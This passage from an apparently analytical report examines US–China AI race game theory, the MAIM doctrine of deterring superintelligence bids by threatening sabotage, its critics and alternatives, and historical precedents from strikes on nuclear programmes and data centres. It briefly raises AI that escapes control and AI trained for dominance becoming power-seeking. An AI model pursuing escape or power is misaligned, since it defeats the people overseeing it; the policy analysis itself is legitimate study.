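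| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | Pauses at any C | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

Two equal rivals both race if C is below 1.6. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a coordination game, where each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. If one rival has a lead of Δ = 0.2 and C is 2, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". If C rises above 3.6, the laggard pauses as well.

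A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes a moratorium easier. Between equal rivals, reducing the prize W to 0.7 or raising the uncertainty σ to 0.2 lowers the 1.6 figure to about 0.8.

These thresholds assume that even when both states pause, one of them eventually wins, and does so safely. A laggard that agrees to a pause at Δ = 0.2 therefore accepts an 88 percent chance of losing. A treaty that stopped anyone from building superintelligence would give the laggard more reason to sign and the frontrunner less.

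### Where the models disagree

The models differ most sharply on whether the prospect of a worse catastrophe encourages restraint. It does in the models of Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues, and shared risk has a similar effect in Root's. In Tan's model, the severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to deploy.

The disagreement comes mostly from what each state expects its rival to do. Tan compares leading with following, which leaves out the case where neither state deploys. In the example above, that case is worth zero to both, while deploying alone is worth −30, so State A would hold back if it were sure that State B would too. The suicide region is thus a coordination game in which Tan assumes that the rival will go ahead, because he considers acceleration the default once a race is under way.

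The forum essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* instead compares building alone with nobody building. If doom is k times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the chance of doom exceeds 1/(1 + k). This threshold is 10 percent if k is 9 and 1 percent if k is 99. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the threshold, because nobody loses if nobody builds. Martin and Kelly's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) also argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

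Both comparisons are legitimate, but at different times. Before a race, or during a pause that both sides can check, State A can reasonably ask what happens if nobody builds. Once State A believes that State B is weeks from success, Tan's assumption looks more realistic, and restraint makes sense for State A only if it has evidence that State B will stop.

### Unequal sides, poor information and private companies

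Restraint is fragile when governments see the danger differently, because one unworried government is enough to start a race. In the example from Abraham and colleagues, if State A puts c at 25 but State B puts it at 10, State B will accelerate whatever State A does, and State A, knowing this, will accelerate too.

Tan's finding that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference also fails when the sides are unequal. If State A thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than State B's, its threshold for deploying becomes

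[I − D(π_self − π_rival)]/π_self.

With I = 10 and D = 500, a difference of two percentage points is enough to bring the threshold to zero. State A would then deploy to keep State B from doing so, even if AGI were worth nothing to State A, and it would hurry more if it feared catastrophe more. Conversely, a government that trusted its rival's safety work more than its own would have reason to hold back.

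Better information about a rival's progress can make a race safer or more dangerous. Tan finds that reliable monitoring calms a race as long as it shows that the rival is far from success, because the leader can then take its time over safety. But a lagging state that learns its rival is close may rush out an unsafe system, and State A's intelligence report is this kind of news. Roussel and colleagues suspect, but have not modelled, that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium easier to sustain.

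All four models treat each country as a single decision-maker, though private companies do most AI development. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. A result much like the suicide region can therefore arise without a foreign rival.

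### What invented payoffs can establish

Models can refute the claim, made by some advocates of racing, that racing is always in a state's interest. Work by Abraham and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues shows that this doesn't follow even if the winner gains a great deal and the rivals distrust each other. Models also identify the beliefs a government would have to change, such as its estimate of the shared cost or its confidence that the other side is holding back.

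These models can't establish which game the United States and China are playing, because nobody has measured c, C or D. In the first example, raising c from 15 to 17 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and no government could estimate the cost of losing control of AI that precisely. The moratorium model's result also depends heavily on the level of risk. If the risk were 5 percent instead of 15 percent, the lowest C at which equal rivals could agree to pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

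Roussel and colleagues offer some evidence that people have come to see losing control of AI as more harmful, including open letters from researchers, government summits and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. This is reasonable evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show how a president or party leader would weigh catastrophe against defeat with eight weeks to decide. Rendall and colleagues consider the effects of AGI on international relations very hard to predict, because uncertainty about the technology interacts with uncertainty about how societies will respond to it.

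## Threatening sabotage as a deterrent

In Root's model, sabotage is a trap for two governments that can't trust each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could instead keep the peace. They argue that no state would bid for sole control of superintelligence if it expected its rivals to disable the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

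The idea of attacking data centres predates MAIM. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI, whose members would be willing to bomb data centres that violated it. Yudkowsky wanted force to back an agreement that states had already made, whereas MAIM in its simplest form needs no agreement because each state acts out of fear for its own safety.

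### The argument and its safeguards

The argument has four premises:

- A state that alone has superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival.
- Those rivals can see it coming in time.
- They are able to sabotage the project.
- They can make a believable threat to do so.

Under the first premise, the leading state can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its AI, but if it loses control, the AI endangers everyone, including that state's allies. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs do AI research with no human involvement. This would drive an intelligence explosion, and they propose it as a red line, meaning a step that would provoke sabotage.

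They arrange the possible attacks in order of severity, as an escalation ladder:

1. Covert sabotage, such as secretly degrading a training run
2. Open cyberattacks
3. Physical attacks on data centres and other AI infrastructure
4. Wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI

A state that escalates gradually gives its rival chances to back down and learns whether milder attacks are enough. In his analysis for IAPS, Oscar Delaney extends the list of possible attacks to frequent assassinations of leading researchers, nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would destroy electronics across the United States. He thinks attacks become much less likely as they become more severe.

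In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress measures that would make this standoff safer. States would tell each other which steps might provoke which attacks, connect those attacks to specific security interests, and keep discussing where the red lines are. They would avoid hardening their AI projects so heavily that a rival saw it as a drastic escalation. In time they would let each other check where chips are and inspect data centres. Delaney adds that a government wanting MAIM to work should build its data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity.

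MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation, and its critics complained that the original paper blurred the two. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* both predicts that MAIM will become the default and urges the United States to clarify its position on rival projects.

Delaney puts rough odds on the forecast, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months and, if they did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. If each figure were ten points lower, it would be 15 percent. On his original figures, there is also a 17 percent chance that China attacks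 successfully and the United States refuses to back down, which could lead to a major war.

### How large a lead would be dangerous

The first premise depends on the gap between rivals. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the gap would become large enough, because China had stayed about six months behind the United States and could probably steal a model it couldn't build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a similar point with numbered capability levels. AI at level 30 might let a state dominate a rival at level 15 but give it little power over a rival at level 29.

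One defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, agreed that the gap between rivals matters more than their level of capability, but argued that recursive self-improvement could widen the gap. A follower that is 93 days behind, as Raschka found for the best open-weight model, normally lacks 93 days of progress. If recursive self-improvement made the leader ten times as fast, the follower would lack two and a half years of ordinary progress while still being 93 days behind. The defender also counted stealing model weights as sabotage, because it narrows the gap.

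This answers the objection about small leads, but it makes the second premise harder to meet. The faster the recursion, the more dangerous a short lead becomes and the less time rivals have to notice it. Delaney sees a middle range, where recursion takes months or years, as fast enough to threaten China but slow enough for China to respond. MAIM fits that range much better than it fits a recursion lasting a few weeks.

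### The threshold problem

AI research offers no event as clear as a nuclear attack. Suppose that State B's AI does half of the project's research in January and takes over another five percentage points every month. State A would struggle to explain why it tolerated 75 percent in June but attacked over 80 percent in July. Critics call this salami slicing, because State B reaches its goal in steps too small to justify a war.

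METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how awkward the proposed red line could be to apply. Progress had almost doubled in speed, but AI still needed human help with the most important parts of model training, so Anthropic had not crossed a line set at full autonomy. A project could get most of the benefit of recursive self-improvement and still avoid crossing that line for a long time by having one engineer approve each experiment.

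Abecassis finds further problems. A model that is good at programming is likely to be good at AI research too, so a state can't forbid dangerous projects while allowing ordinary ones. Even developers can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training with better software. Foreign intelligence services have to judge all this from a distance, and they have often misread secret weapons programmes.

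Inspection would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand it. MIRI's Abecassis objects that this is circular. State A needs inspectors to find out whether State B has crossed the line, but its threat to punish a crossing is weak until it can detect one. To get inspectors in, State A might have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, such as State B's power grid, and State B would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

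Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" also constrain people. If State B misjudged the line, it would learn where the line was from a first, limited act of sabotage.

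The power grid is a weak comparison, though, because a state can stay well away from attacking a grid while giving up almost nothing, and it knows when it is attacking one. An AI company moves towards the red line whenever it improves its product, and may not know how close it is. Ambiguity about the line would therefore restrain State B only if State B gave up a good deal of ordinary progress to keep a safe distance.

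The two sides also disagree about how fast a recursion would run. Abecassis fears that it could finish before anyone reacts, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months or years. According to State A's report, the intelligence explosion is eight weeks away, so State B has not yet crossed the proposed line. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, State A has eight weeks for warnings and then at least several more weeks in which sabotage could still work. If Abecassis is right, it may have little more than the eight weeks.

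Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Factories and large buildings are easier to watch than research, and states would have more time to respond because superintelligence would be further off. But enforcing this line would prevent or delay many harmless uses of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might need earlier lines if a recursion proved too fast. It is too late for State A to draw such a line, because State B already has its chips.

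### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Hendrycks and Khoja think that today's AI projects are easy to sabotage. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres so large and hot that a state can't easily put them underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of new chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company would rather spend on getting ahead.

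Their critics mostly accept that sabotage could delay AI development, but doubt that it could do more. Developers watch training runs closely and can restart from a saved copy if something goes wrong. They can also cut the power before an attack on the hardware spreads. In tabletop games that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI, but he had not yet seen sabotage, or even missile strikes, stop development. The physical effects of such attacks are uncertain, but a state would need to hit many targets at once to destroy a whole programme.

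Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the threat of sabotage would weaken with time. Better algorithms and chips would keep reducing the hardware a project needs, until it no longer depended on a few huge sites. A leading project could also use large numbers of AIs to find and fix its own security flaws. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left, and a mistaken belief about one data centre could start a war.

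Even reliable sabotage might not deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the original paper, observed that a state which gives up its project loses the project, which is also what it loses if a rival sabotages it. So it might as well try. A little algebra shows when this is true. Let V be the value to State B of succeeding, q the chance that sabotage stops it, and L whatever it loses by being stopped that it would have kept by giving up. If giving up is worth zero, State B makes the bid when

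(1 − q)V > qL.

If State B loses nothing when sabotage stops its attempt (L = 0), it will try however good the sabotage is. If success is worth 100 to State B (V = 100) and sabotage works 80 percent of the time, L must be above 25 to deter it. If sabotage works only half the time, L must be above 100. These numbers are invented, but the case where L is zero is the objection Rehman and his colleagues raise.

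Some of L comes from wasted investment, and the rest has to come from damage beyond the AI project. Specialists in deterrence distinguish denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from punishment, which imposes losses even if the action succeeds. Abecassis argues that sabotage provides too little denial, so MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is more likely to escalate. The calculation is also less favourable to peace if State B expects State A to continue its own AI work, because giving up is then worth less than zero to State B. Delaney concludes that a state that threatens sabotage would probably have to offer to limit its own project too.

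Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a state insists on racing. The threat would push that state towards slower and less risky methods, and defending against it would use up resources. They add that a rival that refused inspection and hardened its data centres would reveal its hostile intentions, allowing others to "justifiably consider sober next steps". The first two points are reasonable, but the third is dangerous because a project might harden its data centres only to protect itself from terrorists or thieves.

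### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A cyberattack on an American AI project might bring a severe response. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be riskier. If China's leaders preferred American dominance to nuclear war, the United States could ignore their threats of sabotage. It might even threaten massive retaliation in advance, then hide and harden its AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney consider this risky but not obviously riskier than a poorly coordinated version of MAIM.

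Governments regard training AI as normal and bombing data centres as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials understand superintelligence, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Rehman and his colleagues call sabotage threats "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that its rivals are defending themselves. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, so its case doesn't show whether a government would attack a nuclear power like State B over research.

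A threat of covert sabotage is more believable because carrying it out is less risky. Hendrycks and Khoja note that sabotage doesn't need to be traceable to discourage a project, since a state may fear it without knowing who would do it. This is true of sabotage in general, but a specific warning is harder to deliver in secret. If State B's training run fails and its engineers blame faulty chips, State B loses some time but learns nothing about State A's red line. To communicate that red line, State A would have to admit to the sabotage and face the retaliation that secrecy was supposed to avoid.

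### Why MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Unlike nuclear deterrence, which is a promise to retaliate after an attack, MAIM is a standing threat to strike first. Sabotage would usually be preventive because State B's project is not an attack in progress, although MAIM's supporters often call it preemption.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A rival's progress in AI research |
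| What must survive | The weapons used to retaliate | Nothing, since the threat comes before any attack |
| What must stay vulnerable | Each side's cities | Each side's AI projects |
| What a state risks by waiting | Little, if its weapons are well hidden | The chance to stop the project |

The last row matters most for crisis stability. State A could lose its secret access to State B's computers whenever State B repairs a flaw, whereas a hidden submarine will still be there next month. State B's AI will also get better at finding flaws as it approaches the breakthrough. State A's threat is therefore likely to be weakest when State A most needs it, which gives State A a reason to act early.

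Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, which depended on neither side being able to disarm the other. He and his colleagues had warned that two governments watching each other's AI for a moment nobody can define could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted could also block their attacks, so the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to hurry.

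Hendrycks and Khoja say that the comparison with MAD was only a teaching aid and that critics apply the wrong standard, because MAIM has to delay a dangerous project for some years, until states can verify an agreement, whereas MAD had to prevent nuclear war for generations. They also argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Since states would spy on each other and prepare sabotage anyway, they think it is better to set rules for this conduct.

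They are right that the temptation to sabotage would exist without MAIM. But announcing a doctrine would lead armed forces to plan and train for the attacks, lead leaders to stake their reputations on them, and weaken the belief that civilian data centres are off limits. The doctrine is worth these harms only if its rules are widely adopted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM can restrain the people running AI projects only if they already believe in it, and that a single important person who "doesn't get the word" could cause a disaster. They also worry that states would train AI to prevail over their enemies, which could make it more inclined to seek power. On the other hand, a successful standoff would give researchers more time to make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say which effect would be larger, or whether MAIM is more likely than an unrestrained race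 to end in nuclear war.

### Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, published in February 2026, is based on a forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. Discoveries would still need testing and weapons would still need manufacturing. He therefore sees no single moment that would offer one state absolute power and so justify an attack. He expects the greater danger to come from a series of smaller shocks, such as a terrorist's engineered virus or an AI that escapes control, which bombing a rival's data centres would do little to prevent.

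The strategy has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and would show restraint in using new capabilities. The United States would improve its intelligence on AI progress in China and elsewhere, and on dangerous incidents. It would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make itself harder to hurt by dispersing and defending its AI infrastructure, protecting power and water systems, and preparing to operate while parts of its networks were down.

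Mazarr's promise of restraint faces the commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them, and Mazarr agrees that promises alone would not be enough. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja overlook that states could build trust deliberately. They acknowledge that this is very hard if State A is certain that State B will gain a decisive advantage, but say it is more feasible if State A has doubts.

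Mazarr wants AI projects to be dispersed and well defended so that nobody is tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy hardening as a warning sign, since it removes the rival's ability to stop a recursion. Which of them is right depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is gradual, protection calms both sides because a protected project poses no short-term threat. If a recursion can produce a decisive lead in months, protection lets the leader carry it out with little fear of sabotage.

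The assumption that progress will be gradual was easier to defend in February 2026 than it is now. But the acceleration at Anthropic doesn't show that a sudden leap is coming, and faster research may still be slow to produce weapons. Mazarr allows that he could be wrong about the pace, and describes intelligence and resilience as shock absorbers that would help even if progress became rapid. He also concedes that leaders who expected a sudden leap might attack whether or not they were right, though he thought at the time that neither government expected one.

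In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) share Mazarr's interest in resilience but rely less on a forecast. Mueller also co-authored the RAND critique of MAIM. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the AI-enabled weapons an adversary might field, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The country could then survive the arrival of AGI, however it unfolded, with as many options left as possible. They took inspiration from the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

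The weakness of AGI Rideout is that its defences must be ready in time. A government can prepare for faster cyberattacks and larger drone swarms because it knows roughly what to expect, but it can't build a defence against a weapon that nobody has yet imagined. A rival that had just invented such a weapon would still have to produce enough of it and risk nuclear retaliation, so the strategy needs to protect only some essential capabilities, above all the ability to strike back.

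### What each strategy would advise State A to do

These writers' strategies imply different first moves in the eight-week case, though none of them discusses it. Under MAIM, State A would warn State B within days that fully automated AI research would lead to sabotage. It would demand an inspection and offer to accept the same limits on its own research. If State B refused, State A would begin with covert sabotage or a limited cyberattack and explain privately what it wanted. Missiles would remain a last resort. Abecassis's analysis suggests that State A should expect these attacks to delay State B and use the time to negotiate controls on chips.

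Under Resilient Equilibrium, State A would promise not to attack and ask State B to promise the same and to give assurances about how it would use its AI. State A would also put more effort into checking the report, share warnings about terrorism and loss of control, and speed up its AI work enough to stay close behind. Under AGI Rideout, it would concentrate on what it could protect in eight weeks. It might disconnect vital military systems from outside networks, send more submarines to sea, move copies of its models to several sites and prepare its power grid for attack. It would need to tell State B about the submarines, because deploying them without notice could look like preparation for war.

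The choice depends largely on which mistake State A fears more. If the report has an even chance of being wrong, following MAIM gives State A an even chance of sabotaging a project that was nowhere near success. If State A followed AGI Rideout instead and the report was wrong, it would waste some money but end up with better defences. If the report is right and State B's success would be decisive, defensive measures might fail, and sabotage could give State A months that it badly needs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence is most worth considering when there is substantial evidence of an imminent catastrophe or decisive advantage, and a single report with even odds of being right falls far short of that.

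State A could protect its submarines and power grid while deciding among the three strategies, since doing so is compatible with all of them. But it could not both promise never to attack State B's AI and threaten to sabotage it. If it made the promise in the first week and the threat in the fifth, State B would have reason to doubt both.

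## What past attacks suggest about cyber, conventional and nuclear escalation

MAIM assumes that an attack could delay a rival's AI project long enough to matter. No government has openly attacked one, so the nearest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes and from Iran's strikes on commercial data centres in 2026.

### Five attacks and what followed

| Attack | Aim | Delay | Retaliation | What the target did next |
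|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, against Iran, about 2009–10 | Slow uranium enrichment without a war | Disputed, at most about two years | Probably later cyberattacks on American banks and Saudi Aramco | Replaced the damaged machines and installed thousands more |
| Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Deny Iraq plutonium | Iraq never rebuilt the reactor | No military response | Began a larger programme in secret |
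| Israel's strike on a Syrian reactor, 2007 | Deny Syria plutonium | Syria never rebuilt the reactor | None | Cleared the site and denied that it had held a reactor |
| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Destroy enrichment sites | Estimates ran from months to two years | Missiles fired at Israel and at an American base in Qatar | Suspended cooperation with inspectors |
| Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres, March 2026 | Retaliate for American and Israeli attacks | Some sites still offline after six months | Impossible to separate from the war already under way | Amazon told customers to move elsewhere |

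Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium while showing the plant's operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. American officials later put the delay at eighteen months to two years, but Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the evidence for any large effect was weak and that the attack may even have benefited Iran. Even a delay of a few months would take State A well past its eight-week deadline. But the attackers needed years to prepare, and their target ran the same machines in much the same way every day, whereas an AI project changes its software constantly.

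Iraq's response to the raid on Osirak makes the raid look less successful than it first appears. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that Iraq had no committed weapons programme before the raid and started one because of it. Iraq switched from plutonium to enriched uranium and hid the work, which ended only with the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Syria, by contrast, could not easily start again after Israel's 2007 strike because it had relied heavily on North Korean help. Israel also said nothing publicly about its part in the strike until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to pretend that he had lost nothing worth avenging.

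In 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities and killed nuclear scientists, and American aircraft hit the deeply buried plant at Fordow. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Inspectors lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so foreign governments knew less about the programme after the strikes than before. State A should expect a similar loss of information if it bombs State B, and its eight-week estimate, however poor, would probably be better than any it could make afterwards.

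### The data centres in the Gulf

According to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026), Iranian drones damaged two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a facility in Bahrain, all belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Iran was not trying to stop an AI project. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV presents the strikes as retaliation in *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026).

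The damage lasted much longer than a typical outage. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that are supposed to keep working if a neighbouring zone fails. In September, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones, and that AWS could not recover data in one of its three zones in the Emirates. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* concludes that backup zones are of limited use when an attacker destroys several in the same region.

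Customers permanently lost data that they had stored only in the affected places. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that they kept other work running by shifting it to other regions. Amazon had committed $220 billion to new infrastructure in 2026. Drones can therefore put a data centre out of use for at least six months, but they do not stop an owner that has copies and spare capacity elsewhere. The attacks may also make future targets harder to hit. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates is considering underground data centres.

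### Attacks that governments considered and rejected

None of the five attacks hit a country with nuclear weapons. Governments choose targets partly because they expect to survive the response, so the mild retaliation in most of these cases is weak evidence of what a nuclear power would do. Attacks that governments decided against are better evidence.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a personal essay, lists the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell among those who favoured striking the Soviet Union before it caught up. Russell's proposal was closer to an ultimatum, using the threat of war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic energy. American leaders had practical reasons not to attack. They had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and a military review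 the next year concluded that a planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities would not by itself bring surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun Western Europe.

The United States came closer to acting against China. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes how President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in July 1963 about action against China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev showed no interest. A 1964 State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify the risks of an attack, that bombers might miss some facilities, and that even a successful attack would only delay the programme. That September, President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, and China tested one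 in October.

In 1969 China had a small nuclear arsenal and was fighting the Soviet Union on their border. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. The response was discouraging, and the Soviet Union didn't attack. Of these cases, this one is the closest to State A's, because the target could already have retaliated with a few nuclear weapons.

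In June 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, as the North removed fuel from which it could extract plutonium for weapons. Defense Secretary William Perry was confident that the strike would destroy the reactor, but he expected it to start a war. Military planners estimated that the war could cause more than half a million American and South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days. Even sending reinforcements was risky, since North Korea might attack before they arrived. While officials were meeting to discuss the reinforcements, former president Jimmy Carter called from Pyongyang to say that North Korea was willing to freeze its programme. The agreement that followed held back plutonium production for about eight years, much longer than most estimates of the delay caused by Stuxnet or the 2025 strikes, though North Korea still tested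 a bomb in 2006.

In all these cases, officials doubted that an attack would end the threat and feared that it might start a war. In 1964 they also doubted that the new weapon would give China a decisive advantage, which was an important reason for restraint. State A's leaders may not have that reason.

### Why an AI project is a different kind of target

A strike could destroy a large part of State B's computing power, which, like a reactor, takes a long time to replace. Suppose State B spreads its work evenly over ten sites and State A destroys six. In Cotra's simple model, where labour and computing power matter equally, human researchers with 40 percent of their chips would work at about 63 percent of their former speed, so eight weeks of work would take nearly thirteen. If AI running on those same chips did all the research, labour would also fall to 40 percent, and the work would take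 twenty weeks. The strike would therefore delay State B by about five to twelve weeks, or less if State B moved its work to commercial data centres that State A had not attacked.

Model weights are easier to protect from an attack than the physical parts of a nuclear programme. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. An attacker that could count a rival's reactors can't know how many copies of the weights exist. State B could therefore lose the data centre that trained its best model and still have the model.

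Researchers' knowledge also survives an attack on buildings. Iraq and Iran rebuilt because they had people who understood the work, while Syria apparently had too few. State B would have thousands of engineers, and the weights of an AI able to do research would preserve some of their skill. Killing researchers, as Israel did in 2025, would take far longer than eight weeks to affect a large AI industry, and State B would regard it as an act of war.

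State B also has nuclear weapons, but attacking it wouldn't necessarily be suicidal. India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days in May 2025 and then agreed to a ceasefire. The next month, Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers of a type that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia didn't respond with nuclear weapons. But none of these attackers claimed it had to keep striking until its enemy gave up a technology that the enemy thought it needed to survive.

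The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* observes that most American and Chinese data centres will be inside their own countries' borders, which should protect them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Iran could hit an American company in the Gulf without hitting the United States, but if State B kept its best systems at home, State A would have to attack State B's own territory to reach them.

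### What cyberattacks have achieved and what AI may change

Sabotage by computer avoids some of these risks, but its effects have been limited. Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) argues that governments have long described cyber weapons as strategic but almost always used them tactically. These weapons have disrupted particular targets but rarely had broad and lasting effects on a rival. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in the war in Ukraine.

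Sulmeyer gives three reasons: attackers struggle to predict what an operation will do, they must work within complicated secrecy rules, and they have too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI to help most with the shortage of experts, which he considers the main limit so far. AI agents, which can pursue a goal with some independence, could let one team do work that now takes many teams.

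A cyberattack on all of State B's data centres would take a great deal of labour, but AI could supply it. The difficulty of predicting the effects may matter more to State A. It can't rehearse on State B's real systems, so it wouldn't know whether the attack would delay State B by two days or two months, or whether it would spread to a hospital or a military network. State B would also have AI to defend its systems, perhaps better AI than State A's.

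The historical record is less reassuring about more powerful cyberattacks. Iran's response to Stuxnet was limited, but Stuxnet broke only some of the machines at one plant. If AI allowed State A to disable most of State B's computing industry at once, State B would have little reason to treat the attack as ordinary espionage or minor sabotage.

### The proposal to study attacks on a Chinese project

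Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote the CNAS study. He recommends that American officials rehearse a crisis over a Chinese AGI project to work out what would justify intervening and how they would do it. He also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI if China gets there first. He thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough despite the American lead.

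He wants officials to examine diplomatic, covert, cyber and military options, including bombing data centres before China has AGI. At an online event in September, he said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action, according to *"鲁莽至极"，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (Guancha 观察者网, 2026), a Chinese article whose title calls the idea extremely reckless. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes his view that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

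Stokes is much less hopeful about bombing, which he calls the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* begins its French account with that warning. Bombing would also cross a threshold that neither country has crossed against the other. Stokes admits, too, that American intelligence agencies have for decades not been organised to steal technological secrets, so it is doubtful that they could supply the evidence he wants them to define.

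William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, objects that any strike would risk a war between two nuclear powers. He considers it deeply reckless to attack data centres because of how China might use them in future. This is a strong objection to a preventive strike, since the same building can train a dangerous model, run a bank's accounts and serve chatbots. It is a weaker objection to studying the question, since the 1964 study of China helped officials see why they should not attack.

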